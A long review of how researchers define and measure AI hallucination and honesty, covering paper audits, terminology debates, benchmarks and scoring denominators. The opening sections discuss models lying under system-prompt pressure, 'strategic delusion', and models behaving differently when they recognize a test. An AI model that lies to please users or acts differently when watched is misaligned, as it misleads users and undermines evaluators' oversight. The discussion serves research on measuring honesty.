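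A high MASK score does not show that a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 vision-language models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model. These results are compatible because MASK measures how readily a model lies, while winning as an impostor also takes skill.

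System cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models, now often measure honesty and factual accuracy separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers both in a section called "Honesty and hallucinations", but it has separate tests for factual hallucinations, questions with false premises, MASK and "input hallucinations". In an input hallucination, the model claims to have a tool it wasn't given or invents the contents of a missing attachment. This is a borderline case between dishonesty and factual error, because the prompt contains everything the model needs to avoid the mistake, but the model may have misread the prompt rather than pretended.

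Results for a later model, Claude Fable 5, show why separate figures are useful. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the model ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined. Anthropic reports deception separately, in an alignment assessment, and its announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the overall level of misaligned behavior, which includes deception, as low. A model can thus recall many facts, guess too often and seldom deceive, and a single "truthfulness" score would hide these differences.

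Reporting on hallucination benchmarks is still uneven. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination benchmark and omitted even the number of test items.

A model may also behave better than usual when it recognizes a test, which affects tests of honesty more than tests of knowledge. It can decide not to lie, and perhaps to abstain more, but it cannot produce a birthday it never learned. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema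 objects that the card includes little information about how this awareness changed the model's behavior, which makes a low rate of deception hard to interpret.

### Whether the distinction matters

One defense of merging honesty with accuracy is that a user who gets a false answer is misled whether the model is mistaken or lying. Another is that it is hard to establish what a model believes. MASK infers a model's beliefs from consistent answers to neutral questions, but a model could answer consistently for other reasons.

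Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty from factual accuracy but recommend that standards for AI systems focus first on truth. Their proposed standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. An assessor can apply this standard without deciding what the system believes. They also define an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth.

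Evans and colleagues give further reasons for not enforcing honesty alone. A developer could build a system too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs. In a network of AI systems, one part might sincerely pass on a claim that another part knows to be false, much as a company can mislead the public by withholding the truth from its spokesperson. And if training rewards both honesty and stating a convenient falsehood, a system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".

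These are good reasons to check whether statements are true, but not to treat all false statements as one problem, because the remedies differ. Retrieval can help a model that does not know the capital of Australia, but a model that says "Sydney" to please the user already knows the right answer. In one group of MASK examples, the system prompt supplies the facts and encourages the model to tell the user something else, and models lied in this group too.

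Some measures reduce lying without adding knowledge. Ren and colleagues reduced lying by Llama-2-7B by about 12 percentage points by adding an instruction to be honest and truthful. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They chose questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when asked normally and incorrectly when told to lie. Switching off 12 heads reduced the false answers to about the rate of ordinary errors. With 20 heads switched off, the model correctly named Jeff Bezos as the founder of Amazon when asked for a made-up account of him.

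The experiment is less about deception than its title suggests, since a user who asks for a lie is not deceived by getting one. But it shows that researchers can suppress deliberate falsehoods without teaching the model anything, and that the model still makes ordinary errors afterward.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading models hallucinate less than before, while researchers have documented incidents of strategic dishonesty. A developer who measured only accuracy on neutral questions would see the improvement but miss the incidents. Checking only whether a model's statements match its beliefs would miss strategic delusion, because a model that has come to believe a convenient falsehood would pass.

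## How researchers define hallucination in practice

Researchers often write about hallucination without defining it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, for papers released up to 19 April 2024. They found 164 and kept the 103 that dealt with hallucination in some depth. Only 44 of these gave a definition, and 29 explicitly followed an existing framework.

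Papers in the audit more often left hallucination undefined than wrote their own definition. Fifty-nine gave no definition, and if the 29 that followed a framework are all among the 44 with a definition, as the article implies, only 15 wrote their own. The audit nonetheless describes the remaining 73% of papers as defining the term loosely or devising new definitions.

Other research on large language models has the same fault. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for these models, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Some of the 59 papers may also have had little need for a definition. Eight of the 103 papers were about data augmentation, where researchers may "hallucinate" extra training examples on purpose.

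Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also counted 31 distinct frameworks. They reduced each definition to a combination drawn from eight attributes: fluency, plausibility, confidence, intrinsic, extrinsic, non-factual, unfaithful and nonsensical. These allow 255 combinations, so a small difference in wording can produce a new framework. A paper that calls hallucinations "unfaithful or nonsensical" and another that adds "plausible-sounding" would count as two frameworks, though both would probably label the same outputs as hallucinations. The attributes are also hard to apply because the audit defines plausibility as how far a text appears incorrect or unbelievable, the reverse of the usual meaning.

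One definition in the audit requires false information that the input does not support, while another requires a confident but wrong assertion and does not mention an input. Definitions also varied by task. Translation papers mostly described extrinsic hallucination, summarization papers used both "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", and dialogue papers added fluency and agreement with real-world facts.

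Methods of measurement also varied. Of the 87 papers that measured hallucination, 35.2% used statistical metrics (25 kinds in all), 26.1% used specially built datasets or models, 10.2% used human judges, and 28.4% combined human judges with statistical metrics. Many statistical metrics cannot separate the surveys' categories. ROUGE, for example, counts the words that a text shares with a reference text. The summary with the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine would score almost as well as a correct one, and the score would not show whether an error was intrinsic or extrinsic. A paper that adopts a survey's definition may therefore use a metric that measures something else.

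### What annotators were asked

Human annotators need to know what to look for, so papers that use them have more reason to define hallucination. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations published from 2019 to 2024 and found that all but five included a definition. To find these evaluations, they screened 12,418 papers from leading conferences and journals, ranked the 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation by how often those terms appeared, and read the top 150.

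Annotators most often checked outputs against the supplied source. Only seven papers had them use outside knowledge, and in 11 it was unclear what they checked against. The choice of tasks partly explains this, since 31 evaluations covered summarization and only six covered question answering. Still, 49 of the 64 date from 2023 or 2024, when the newer surveys described hallucination mainly as a conflict with facts about the world.

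Few evaluations appear to have used a full taxonomy. Schmidtová and colleagues found 24 that treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, 12 that offered two options, such as hallucinated or not, and 20 that used several categories. They could not tell in 11 cases. These figures add up to 67, so some evaluations may be counted twice. Some of the 20 with several categories used severity scales, which do not sort errors by type.

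The definitions differ on simple cases. Suppose a model summarizes a hospital record and leaves out a drug allergy. In one evaluation, annotators were told to look for missing or incorrect information that could lead to mistakes in treatment after discharge, so the omission would count as a hallucination. A translation study treated omissions as a separate kind of error from hallucinations.

A third definition covers only words that correspond to nothing in the input, so that deleting them corrects the text. Suppose the summary changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. This definition excludes the error because the wrong dose misrepresents something that is in the input, but the error is a clear example of intrinsic hallucination as defined in the survey by Ji and colleagues.

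In another evaluation, annotators judged whether a newspaper would have to print a correction, which tests how serious an error is. The vaguest instructions were to score 0 for "no stuff that is not factual" and 1 for anything incorrect, including gibberish.

Readers often cannot check how annotators applied these definitions. Schmidtová and colleagues found guidelines for 46 evaluations, but only six included examples. Twenty-seven papers did not report agreement between annotators. Where reported, agreement was high in 20 cases, medium in 15 and low in two. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some teams with poor agreement chose not to report it, so the published figures probably make annotation look easier than it is.

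Human evaluation is also becoming relatively less common. Among papers that mention hallucination, the share that also mention human evaluation fell from 70.2% in 2020 to 43.6% in 2024. The number using a language model as the judge rose from one in 2023 to 40 in 2024. A model used as a judge also needs a definition of hallucination, usually given in its prompt.

Schmidtová and colleagues recommend taking definitions from existing literature where possible. They also recommend that authors state what they check the output against, whether unverifiable statements count as hallucinations or only contradictions do, and how finely they divide errors into types. The second recommendation seems more useful because the surveys disagree on all three points, so citing several of them for "hallucination" doesn't make clear which meaning is intended. Agnimo and colleagues point out that differences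 in performance across hallucination benchmarks partly reflect differences in their definitions.

### Usage in other fields

In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) examined how other fields use the word. They searched 14 databases, including PubMed, Scopus and Google Scholar, for work published between January 2013 and 1 October 2023. From 3,753 records, they kept 333 that defined AI hallucination, either in their own words or by citing another paper's definition. More than half of the 333 were about academia (88) or health (82), while only 19 were about summarization and four about translation. They found hardly any definitions from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT.

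The definitions differ in what they compare the output with. A 2017 translation paper describes output that is fluent but "entirely unrelated to the input". A 2023 paper on ChatGPT describes inaccurate output that is unfaithful to the training data, and many other definitions compare the output with facts about the world. Maleki and colleagues selected only records that contain a definition, so their review shows the range of meanings but not how many authors leave the term undefined.

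Their comparison between fields is weaker. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 to extract the key points from each field's definitions, and the summaries are nearly interchangeable, with almost every one mentioning a departure from factual accuracy or from the source. The definitions may be that similar, but ChatGPT may also have left out their differences.

### Whether to replace the word

Some researchers think a better word would reduce the confusion. Maleki and colleagues report two objections to "hallucination" that Østergaard and colleagues raised in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. One is that a language model has no senses, so it cannot perceive something that is not there. The other is that using the word for a machine's faults adds to the stigma of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) adds that human hallucinations are often symptoms of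 a disorder, whereas a model's errors come from its training data and its ordinary way of generating text by probability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a philosophical objection, that the model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything.

"Confabulation" is one popular alternative. In medicine, it means producing false memories without intending to deceive. According to *Confabulation* (2024), many people now prefer the term in public discussion because it does not imply that models have sensory experiences and it signals a lack of malicious intent. But Maleki and colleagues object that it is also linked to mental health conditions.

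They suggest "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization" instead, but each term has a problem. "Fabrication" can imply intent, as one practitioner pointed out in a questionnaire by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. "Stochastic parroting" means repeating training data or its patterns, which describes the claim that Edison invented the light bulb better than it describes three different guesses at a stranger's birthday. "Hasty generalization" means drawing too strong a claim from too little data, so it doesn't cover errors such as a wrong date.

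That questionnaire gives some idea of how many researchers want a new term. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recruited through email, social media and 15 American universities, and received 171 usable responses, 77% of them from academics. Of these respondents, 54.32% preferred "hallucination" or had no alternative. Among the remaining responses, 40.46% proposed "fabrication", or roughly 18% of everyone who answered. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) omit this detail in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, citing 40.46% as the share of researchers who prefer the word. Even 18% may be too high, because the question offered "fabrications" and "confabulations" as examples.

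The respondents also disagreed about the meaning of "hallucination". Over 92% considered it a weakness of language models, but about 12% connected it with creativity. Their definitions fell into 12 frameworks. Most referred to factuality or faithfulness to the input, and fewer to the intrinsic and extrinsic types. This is closer to the division in the survey by Lei Huang and colleagues than to the older intrinsic and extrinsic division, though it does not show that the respondents had read either survey. One language-processing academic used similar vocabulary, proposing "inconsistency" for "instruction and context hallucinations" and keeping "hallucination" for factual errors.

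A new word would not remove such disagreements. "Confabulation", for example, already has conflicting technical meanings. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes how Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when a model receives the same input again. Kim and colleagues use it for answers that stay wrong however the question is reworded. If a model named Edison as the inventor of the light bulb every time, however the question was worded, only Kim and colleagues' definition would apply. Other researchers in language processing use "confabulation" and "hallucination" interchangeably, and some of the papers that Maleki and colleagues list propose a replacement for "hallucination" without defining the new term.

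Emily M. Bender and Nanna Inie have more recently proposed the term "undesirable output", according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*. The term avoids comparing models to people, but it would also seem to cover insults and needless refusals. Avoiding stigma is a good reason to consider replacing "hallucination", but clarity is a weaker one, because researchers would still have to say what they check an output against.

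### What the counts can show

The three reviews selected papers in different ways, which largely explains why they found such different shares with a definition.

| Review | Where it looked | Latest work covered | Items reviewed | Share with a definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | ACL Anthology | April 2024 | 103 papers | 43% |
| Maleki and colleagues | 14 databases across many fields | October 2023 | 333 records | 100%, because they selected for it |
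| Schmidtová and colleagues | Leading language-processing conferences and journals | 2024 | 64 human evaluations | 92% |

None of them measures how often researchers use a particular survey's categories. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues do not break down the 29 papers by the framework they followed. Their audit also came too early to show much about the use of taxonomies published in autumn 2023, since only four of the works named in its appendix date from 2024.

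Maleki and colleagues ended their search before Huang and colleagues posted their survey. Their table lists 482 citations for the survey by Ji and colleagues and three for a 2023 paper whose definition matches that of Zhang and colleagues. So these two reviews can show at most the influence of the oldest survey.

The exact counts in the 2024 audit may also be inaccurate. Its appendix lists 14 entries for data-to-text generation, matching the main text, but two papers appear twice. One entry under conversational AI is an entire volume of conference proceedings.

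Keyword searches also miss papers. Schmidtová and colleagues searched for "hallucination" or "confabulation", and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also included "fabrication". Both searches would miss a paper that refers only to "factual errors" or "unfaithful summaries", even if it sorted those errors into intrinsic and extrinsic types. Schmidtová and colleagues then ranked papers by how often they used the keywords, which favors authors who have adopted the word most fully.

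Citation counts don't measure how widely a survey's categories are used, because a paper can cite the survey without using them. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), a thesis, describes the division into factuality and faithfulness in Huang and colleagues' survey, but uses "hallucination" only for factual errors because its dataset concerns scientific facts. By contrast, *HAD* takes its definition from the same survey and develops 11 detailed categories, which it maps to the terms in earlier work.

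Other papers use familiar terms with new meanings. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) uses "intrinsic" for hallucinations that result from a mismatch between what the model has learned and the facts, and "extrinsic" for those that result from a lack of access to outside knowledge. These categories describe causes of error, whereas the older taxonomy describes how an output relates to its source. A search for the words alone would wrongly count this paper as using the older taxonomy.

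Kim and colleagues later audited 91 papers from 2021 to 2025. They sorted the papers' definitions into four groups of their own but did not record which survey's categories each paper used. The influence of the 2023 taxonomies on ordinary research papers therefore remains largely unmeasured. Measuring it would require comparing the labels each paper applied with those in the survey it cites.

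## How far the taxonomies shaped benchmarks

The surveys' taxonomies do not seem to have shaped benchmarks strongly. Few benchmarks label errors with the surveys' types or give each type its own score. Most record only whether an answer is correct or whether a source supports it. A taxonomy's influence is easier to see in benchmarks than in ordinary papers because anyone can inspect a benchmark's labels and scoring rules.

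The table below compares eleven benchmarks. FActScore checks the individual claims in generated biographies, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. RAGTruth and Google's FACTS Grounding test whether a model keeps to the documents in its prompt. HaluEval 2.0 is the question set from *The Dawn After the Dark*. Two are more recent. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures how many specialist facts a model can recall and how often it guesses. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can find unsupported claims in reviews of scientific papers.

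| Benchmark | Date | Reference | Survey types in the labels or metric | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | World facts, in a fixed answer key | No | Correct only where the key contains a refusal |
| HaluEval | 2023 | Supplied text or world knowledge, depending on the task | No, the judgment is yes or no | Not applicable |
| FActScore | 2023 | Wikipedia | No | Not in the score |
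| HaluEval 2.0 | 2024 | World facts | In the labels, but not in the metric | Not scored |
| RAGTruth | 2024 | Supplied text | A similar distinction under other names | Not scored |
| SimpleQA | 2024 | World facts | No | Graded separately |
| FACTS Grounding | 2025 | A long supplied document | No | No credit for sidestepping the request |
| HalluLens | 2025 | Wikipedia, as a stand-in for training data | Yes, redefined versions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" | Scored |
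| *HAD* | 2025 | The prompt, the output itself or world facts | Yes, eleven types under the two categories of Huang and colleagues | Not applicable |
| AA-Omniscience | 2025 | Authoritative publications | No | Scored |
| HalluPeer | 2026 | The paper under review | No, it subdivides nine categories from a 2024 paper | Not applicable |

Only HalluLens and HAD take their main categories from the surveys. Influence seems to have run in both directions between HaluEval 2.0 and the survey by Huang and colleagues. HaluEval 2.0 dealt with factuality hallucination, a category the survey had already used, and the revised survey later included some of the benchmark's finer types. Even so, HaluEval 2.0's two scores, the share of hallucinated statements in each response and the share of responses with at least one such statement, do not separate the types.

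The last column shows that the older benchmarks mostly ignored abstention, whereas SimpleQA, HalluLens and AA-Omniscience all record it. The 2023 taxonomies do not account for this change because they classify faulty outputs and have no category for a model that declines to answer.

### Benchmarks that the surveys classified afterwards

TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FActScore all came out before autumn 2023, so Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues could only fit them into their taxonomies afterwards. According to Bang and colleagues, both surveys treat TruthfulQA as a test of factuality hallucination, while Cunxiang Wang and colleagues treat it as a test of factuality. Bang and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues because many TruthfulQA errors repeat human misconceptions from the training data, which Bang and colleagues do not count as hallucination, and because some of the questions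 have answers that change over time.

TruthfulQA's scoring is a more serious problem than its classification. Most researchers use the multiple-choice version, which takes the model's answer to be the option with the highest total log probability. Bang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-405B this way and then let it answer freely. On more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, the multiple-choice method had marked the model wrong when it may have been right. One question is who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar". The listed answer is that nobody knows. Llama replied that people often attribute the remark to Freud, though without solid evidence, and this counted as an error. With so many doubtful marks, a TruthfulQA score is a poor measure of either factuality or hallucination.

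HaluEval fits the taxonomies badly for another reason. It tests detection, so a high score says little about how often the model itself hallucinates.

Even when a benchmark sorts hallucinations into types, later researchers may discard them. Agnimo and colleagues, who used RAGTruth to test measures of model uncertainty, reduced its annotations to a single yes-or-no label for each response. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the distinction between contradiction and unsupported addition that Ji and colleagues' survey had made central.

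### Benchmarks built on survey types

*HAD* makes the fullest use of a survey's taxonomy. It trains language models to recognize eleven types of hallucination, mark the faulty words and correct them. Some of these types subdivide those of Huang and colleagues. For example, *HAD* splits inconsistency with the supplied text into contradiction, baseless information and omission. Zhang and colleagues expressly excluded omission from hallucination.

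To make the training data, the team had GPT-4o insert a specified type of error into each correct answer. Two annotators then checked a sample for the test set, and only 66% of the raw examples passed. The final test set has 1,124 hallucinated outputs and as many correct ones. The larger model, HAD-14B, correctly decided whether an output contained a hallucination in 89.1% of cases and gave the exact label in 83.1%. Because only half the outputs contain hallucinations, the six-point gap means the model detected but misclassified about 12% of the hallucinations.

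It did worst on factual errors, scoring 36 out of a possible 100 for wrongly recalled facts and 27 for wrongly connected or incomplete ones, mainly because it lacked the knowledge to recognize them as errors. It also confused these two types, much as Huang and colleagues' entity and relation errors are hard to tell apart.

The eleven types also had a drawback, because a version of the model that the team trained to answer only yes or no did better than the full version on several outside test sets. A developer who needs only a warning would probably do better without the types. Because GPT-4o wrote each error to fit a definition, the results show that a model can learn the labels, but not that errors in ordinary use divide neatly into eleven groups.

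Lin and colleagues argue that the distinctions in general taxonomies, such as intrinsic and extrinsic or factuality and faithfulness, are insufficient for peer reviews, where typical errors are misquoting a number from the paper or falsely complaining that it lacks a baseline. They start instead from nine categories, including number, entity and reasoning errors, which they adapted from Akbar and colleagues' 2024 work. Several language models divided these into narrower types, and experts removed overlaps, leaving a tree of 265 categories.

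Lin and colleagues assumed this in their design rather than showing it. They did not compare their labels with those of the surveys, and their own classification test uses only the nine broad categories. They also define hallucination conventionally, as a claim in a review that the paper does not support or shows to be incorrect.

Lin and colleagues did find that existing detectors fail on such reviews. On whole reviews, four specialized detectors scored at most 0.03 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute this to the difficulty of combining evidence from different parts of a long technical paper. On single sentences, a language model with retrieved passages and a few worked examples reached 0.61. These results support giving detectors better evidence, but they do little to show that the surveys' categories were too coarse.

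### The three HalluLens tasks

Bang and colleagues built HalluLens around their redefinition of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. They recommend three existing benchmarks for intrinsic hallucination, all of which give the model a text to work from. One of these, FaithEval, includes passages that contradict common knowledge and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. They wrote three new tasks for extrinsic hallucination.

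The first, PreciseWikiQA, consists of 5,000 short questions such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" A program selects 500 Wikipedia pages at each of ten levels of difficulty. The levels are based on how central a page is in Wikipedia's network of links, which serves as a guide to how often its content appears in training data. A language model writes a question from one section of each page and then answers it from the same section. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, grades the tested models' replies and counts an answer as hallucinated if it is wrong or unverifiable.

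Anyone running the test can generate new questions, so a developer cannot raise a model's score by training it on the old ones. Training on the Wikipedia pages is fair, because the test assumes that every model has already seen them. Scores varied little when the questions were regenerated, with an average standard deviation below 1.01% over three runs. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the generated reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct.

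In the second task, LongWiki, models write at least a paragraph for each of 250 prompts. Software splits each reply into claims and looks for support in Wikipedia. The score, F1@32, combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims divided by 32. A reply with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, gets 80% on the first measure and 75% on the second, for a combined score of about 77%. The second measure prevents a model from scoring well by writing one safe sentence.

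The third task, NonExistentRefusal, consists of questions about things that do not exist. Some have names spliced together from those of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Language models invented the others, which include businesses, events and products. The score is the share of replies that treat the thing as real.

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, nearly all released in 2024. The table gives percentages. Lower is better in the second and fourth results columns, and higher is better in the third.

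| Model | PreciseWikiQA: refused | PreciseWikiQA: wrong when it answered | LongWiki: F1@32 | NonExistentRefusal: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.09 | 48.37 | 51.04 | 13.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.03 | 37.30 | 56.23 | 24.02 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.77 | 26.84 | 61.98 | 6.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.01 | 50.19 | 60.02 | 40.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.77 | 81.19 | 46.08 | 86.36 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.05 | 75.50 | 47.78 | 83.49 |
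| Gemma-2-9B | 22.89 | 76.01 | 52.22 | 40.09 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 19.23 | 68.29 | 56.69 | 40.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.85 | 85.22 | 53.28 | 49.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.93 | 78.08 | 60.11 | 29.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.64 | 51.30 | 58.54 | 39.75 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.68 | 56.24 | 58.50 | 36.94 |
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 45.15 | 75.80 | 42.31 |

No model was best at everything. GPT-4o wrote the most reliable long answers but treated 42% of the invented things as real, compared with 7% for Llama-3.1-405B. The newer Llama-3.3-70B refused far fewer questions than Llama-3.1-70B and answered more of them correctly (40% against 30%), but a larger share of its answers were wrong, and it treated more invented things as real.

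The third task is a flawed measure of hallucination because, as Agnimo and colleagues point out, it measures failure to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements. The Gemma models declined all questions about medicines, real or not, so they got credit for a blanket policy. A Claude model described a nonexistent plant as native to Mexico and added that this was all it could say with confidence. That reply is wrong but less misleading than a page of invented details about the plant, yet the score treats both the same.

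### How close HalluLens comes to a factuality test

HalluLens is meant to measure agreement with training data rather than truth, but both of its tasks that have a reference use Wikipedia, as many factuality tests do. The two kinds of test therefore differ little in practice. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions, for example, come from Wikipedia, and its graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Bang and colleagues suggest that SimpleQA could serve as an approximate test of extrinsic hallucination if researchers reported the share of attempted answers that were wrong, which would require no new labels or access to training data. Under their argument, only benchmarks that depend on current information, such as FreshQA and RealTimeQA, are unsuitable, because a model cannot have learned about events after its training ended.

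The same argument would exclude any test in which the model can search the web, because an answer it has just looked up shows little about what it learned in training. Google followed FACTS Grounding with a broader FACTS Leaderboard for factuality, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improved results.

Wikipedia may also become a worse stand-in over time. HalluLens uses pages dated September 2023. If an editor has since corrected one, a newer model could learn the correction, answer accurately and still count as hallucinating. This should be rare, because the questions are specific and mostly about settled facts.

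Jackson and colleagues present AA-Omniscience as an alternative to HalluLens that checks answers against authoritative sources rather than trying to establish what a model saw in training. Yet both benchmarks consist at least partly of short questions that a program wrote from published text, and both use a language model to grade the answers. For someone reading the scores, how each team treats abstention matters more than this difference in definition.

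Whether a benchmark checks answers against world knowledge or a supplied text matters much more. Vectara's leaderboard measures how often models' summaries of news articles contradict or go beyond the article. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% on it in December 2024. On PreciseWikiQA, which gives the model no text to work from, 45% of the answers GPT-4o attempted were wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists the Vectara leaderboard and AA-Omniscience together under "Factuality and Truthfulness", although a model could do very well on one and badly on the other.

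### Choosing a denominator

Two teams can agree on which answers are wrong and still report very different hallucination rates, because they divide by different totals. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions the model attempted. Jackson and colleagues divide them by all questions the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Here *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. PreciseWikiQA has no partially correct grade, so *p* is zero for its results.

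Suppose GPT-4o is asked 100 PreciseWikiQA questions. At its measured rates, it refuses about 4 and attempts 96, and 45.15% of those, or about 43, are wrong. Wrong answers therefore make up about 91% of the 47 questions it did not answer correctly. Llama-3.1-405B refuses about 57 questions and attempts 43, of which about 12 are wrong. Wrong answers make up about 17% of the 68 questions it did not answer correctly.

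The table adds the smallest Llama model and applies each measure to the results of Bang and colleagues.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 52.6% | 31.6% | 8.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 43.3% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 45.2% | 26.8% | 48.4% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 91% | 17% | 9% |
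| Correct minus wrong, in percentage points | 9.3 | 20.0 | 0.6 |

The models' ranking depends on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest error rate of the three when it attempts an answer, but the lowest on Jackson and colleagues' measure, because it refuses to answer 83% of the questions. GPT-4o gives the most correct answers and the most wrong ones.

The share of attempted answers that are wrong shows how far a user can trust an answer the model has given. Jackson and colleagues' rate is a good measure of how likely the model is to say something false when it cannot produce the right answer, but on its own it does not show how much the model knows.

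The 91% and 17% figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict scores on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong, while Bang and colleagues just ask the questions. Bang and colleagues also call refusals on PreciseWikiQA "false refusals" and report them as a fault, because they assume that every model has seen the answer in training. This is the clearest case of a definition of hallucination affecting how a benchmark is scored. A definition based on truth does not require the assumption that the model should know the answer.

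Readers can easily mistake one denominator for another. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as a share of all answers. But it also reports 54% correct answers and an 88% hallucination rate for one model, and these cannot both be shares of the same total. For that model, an 88% rate means that at most about 40% of all answers were wrong.

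### Recent scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience was released in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without documents or search tools. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

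The main score subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero, so a guess helps on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The score therefore reflects both how much a model knows and how well it avoids bad guesses, which neither accuracy nor the hallucination rate does alone.

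At first only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. Jackson and colleagues also found that general ability was a poor guide to reliability. Llama 3.1 405B, by then an older model, scored well above several newer ones that beat it on most other tests.

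Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version introduced in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 understates the improvement.

The leaders reached similar totals in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11%, and its score implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon is probably the better choice for users who cannot check each answer, while those who can might prefer Fable 5.1 for its higher accuracy.

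The lowest hallucination rate on that leaderboard was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate doesn't always mean a model is good. Before the October revision, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. A model of that size can't know many specialist facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken the top two places for accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. At maximum effort, Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, so it still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly.

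## Explanations by training stage and by incentive

Most surveys trace hallucination to problems in the data, in training, or at inference, when the model generates an answer. Ji and colleagues listed causes of all three kinds in 2022, and Lamba and colleagues still sorted causes this way in 2026. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed another kind of explanation, arguing that learning to predict text leads to false statements even when the training data contain none. They also argue that later training fails to remove these statements because the usual way of grading models rewards guessing.

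### Causes in data, training and inference

Huang and colleagues give a detailed version of the three-stage account. Among the causes in the data, they first list falsehoods and biases that a model memorizes from the web. For instance, a model summarizing a news item about a Dr. Kim adds that Kim is from South Korea, which the item does not mention. The pre-training data also has gaps, because some facts are rare in the text, some changed after training ended, and copyright kept others out. When asked what causes the disease phenylketonuria, a model names the hemoglobin gene instead of the PAH gene, an error they attribute to the scarcity of specialist medical text. Their copyright example is less convincing, because it concerns the ending of a novel published the year before, which might be missing from the training data simply because training had already ended.

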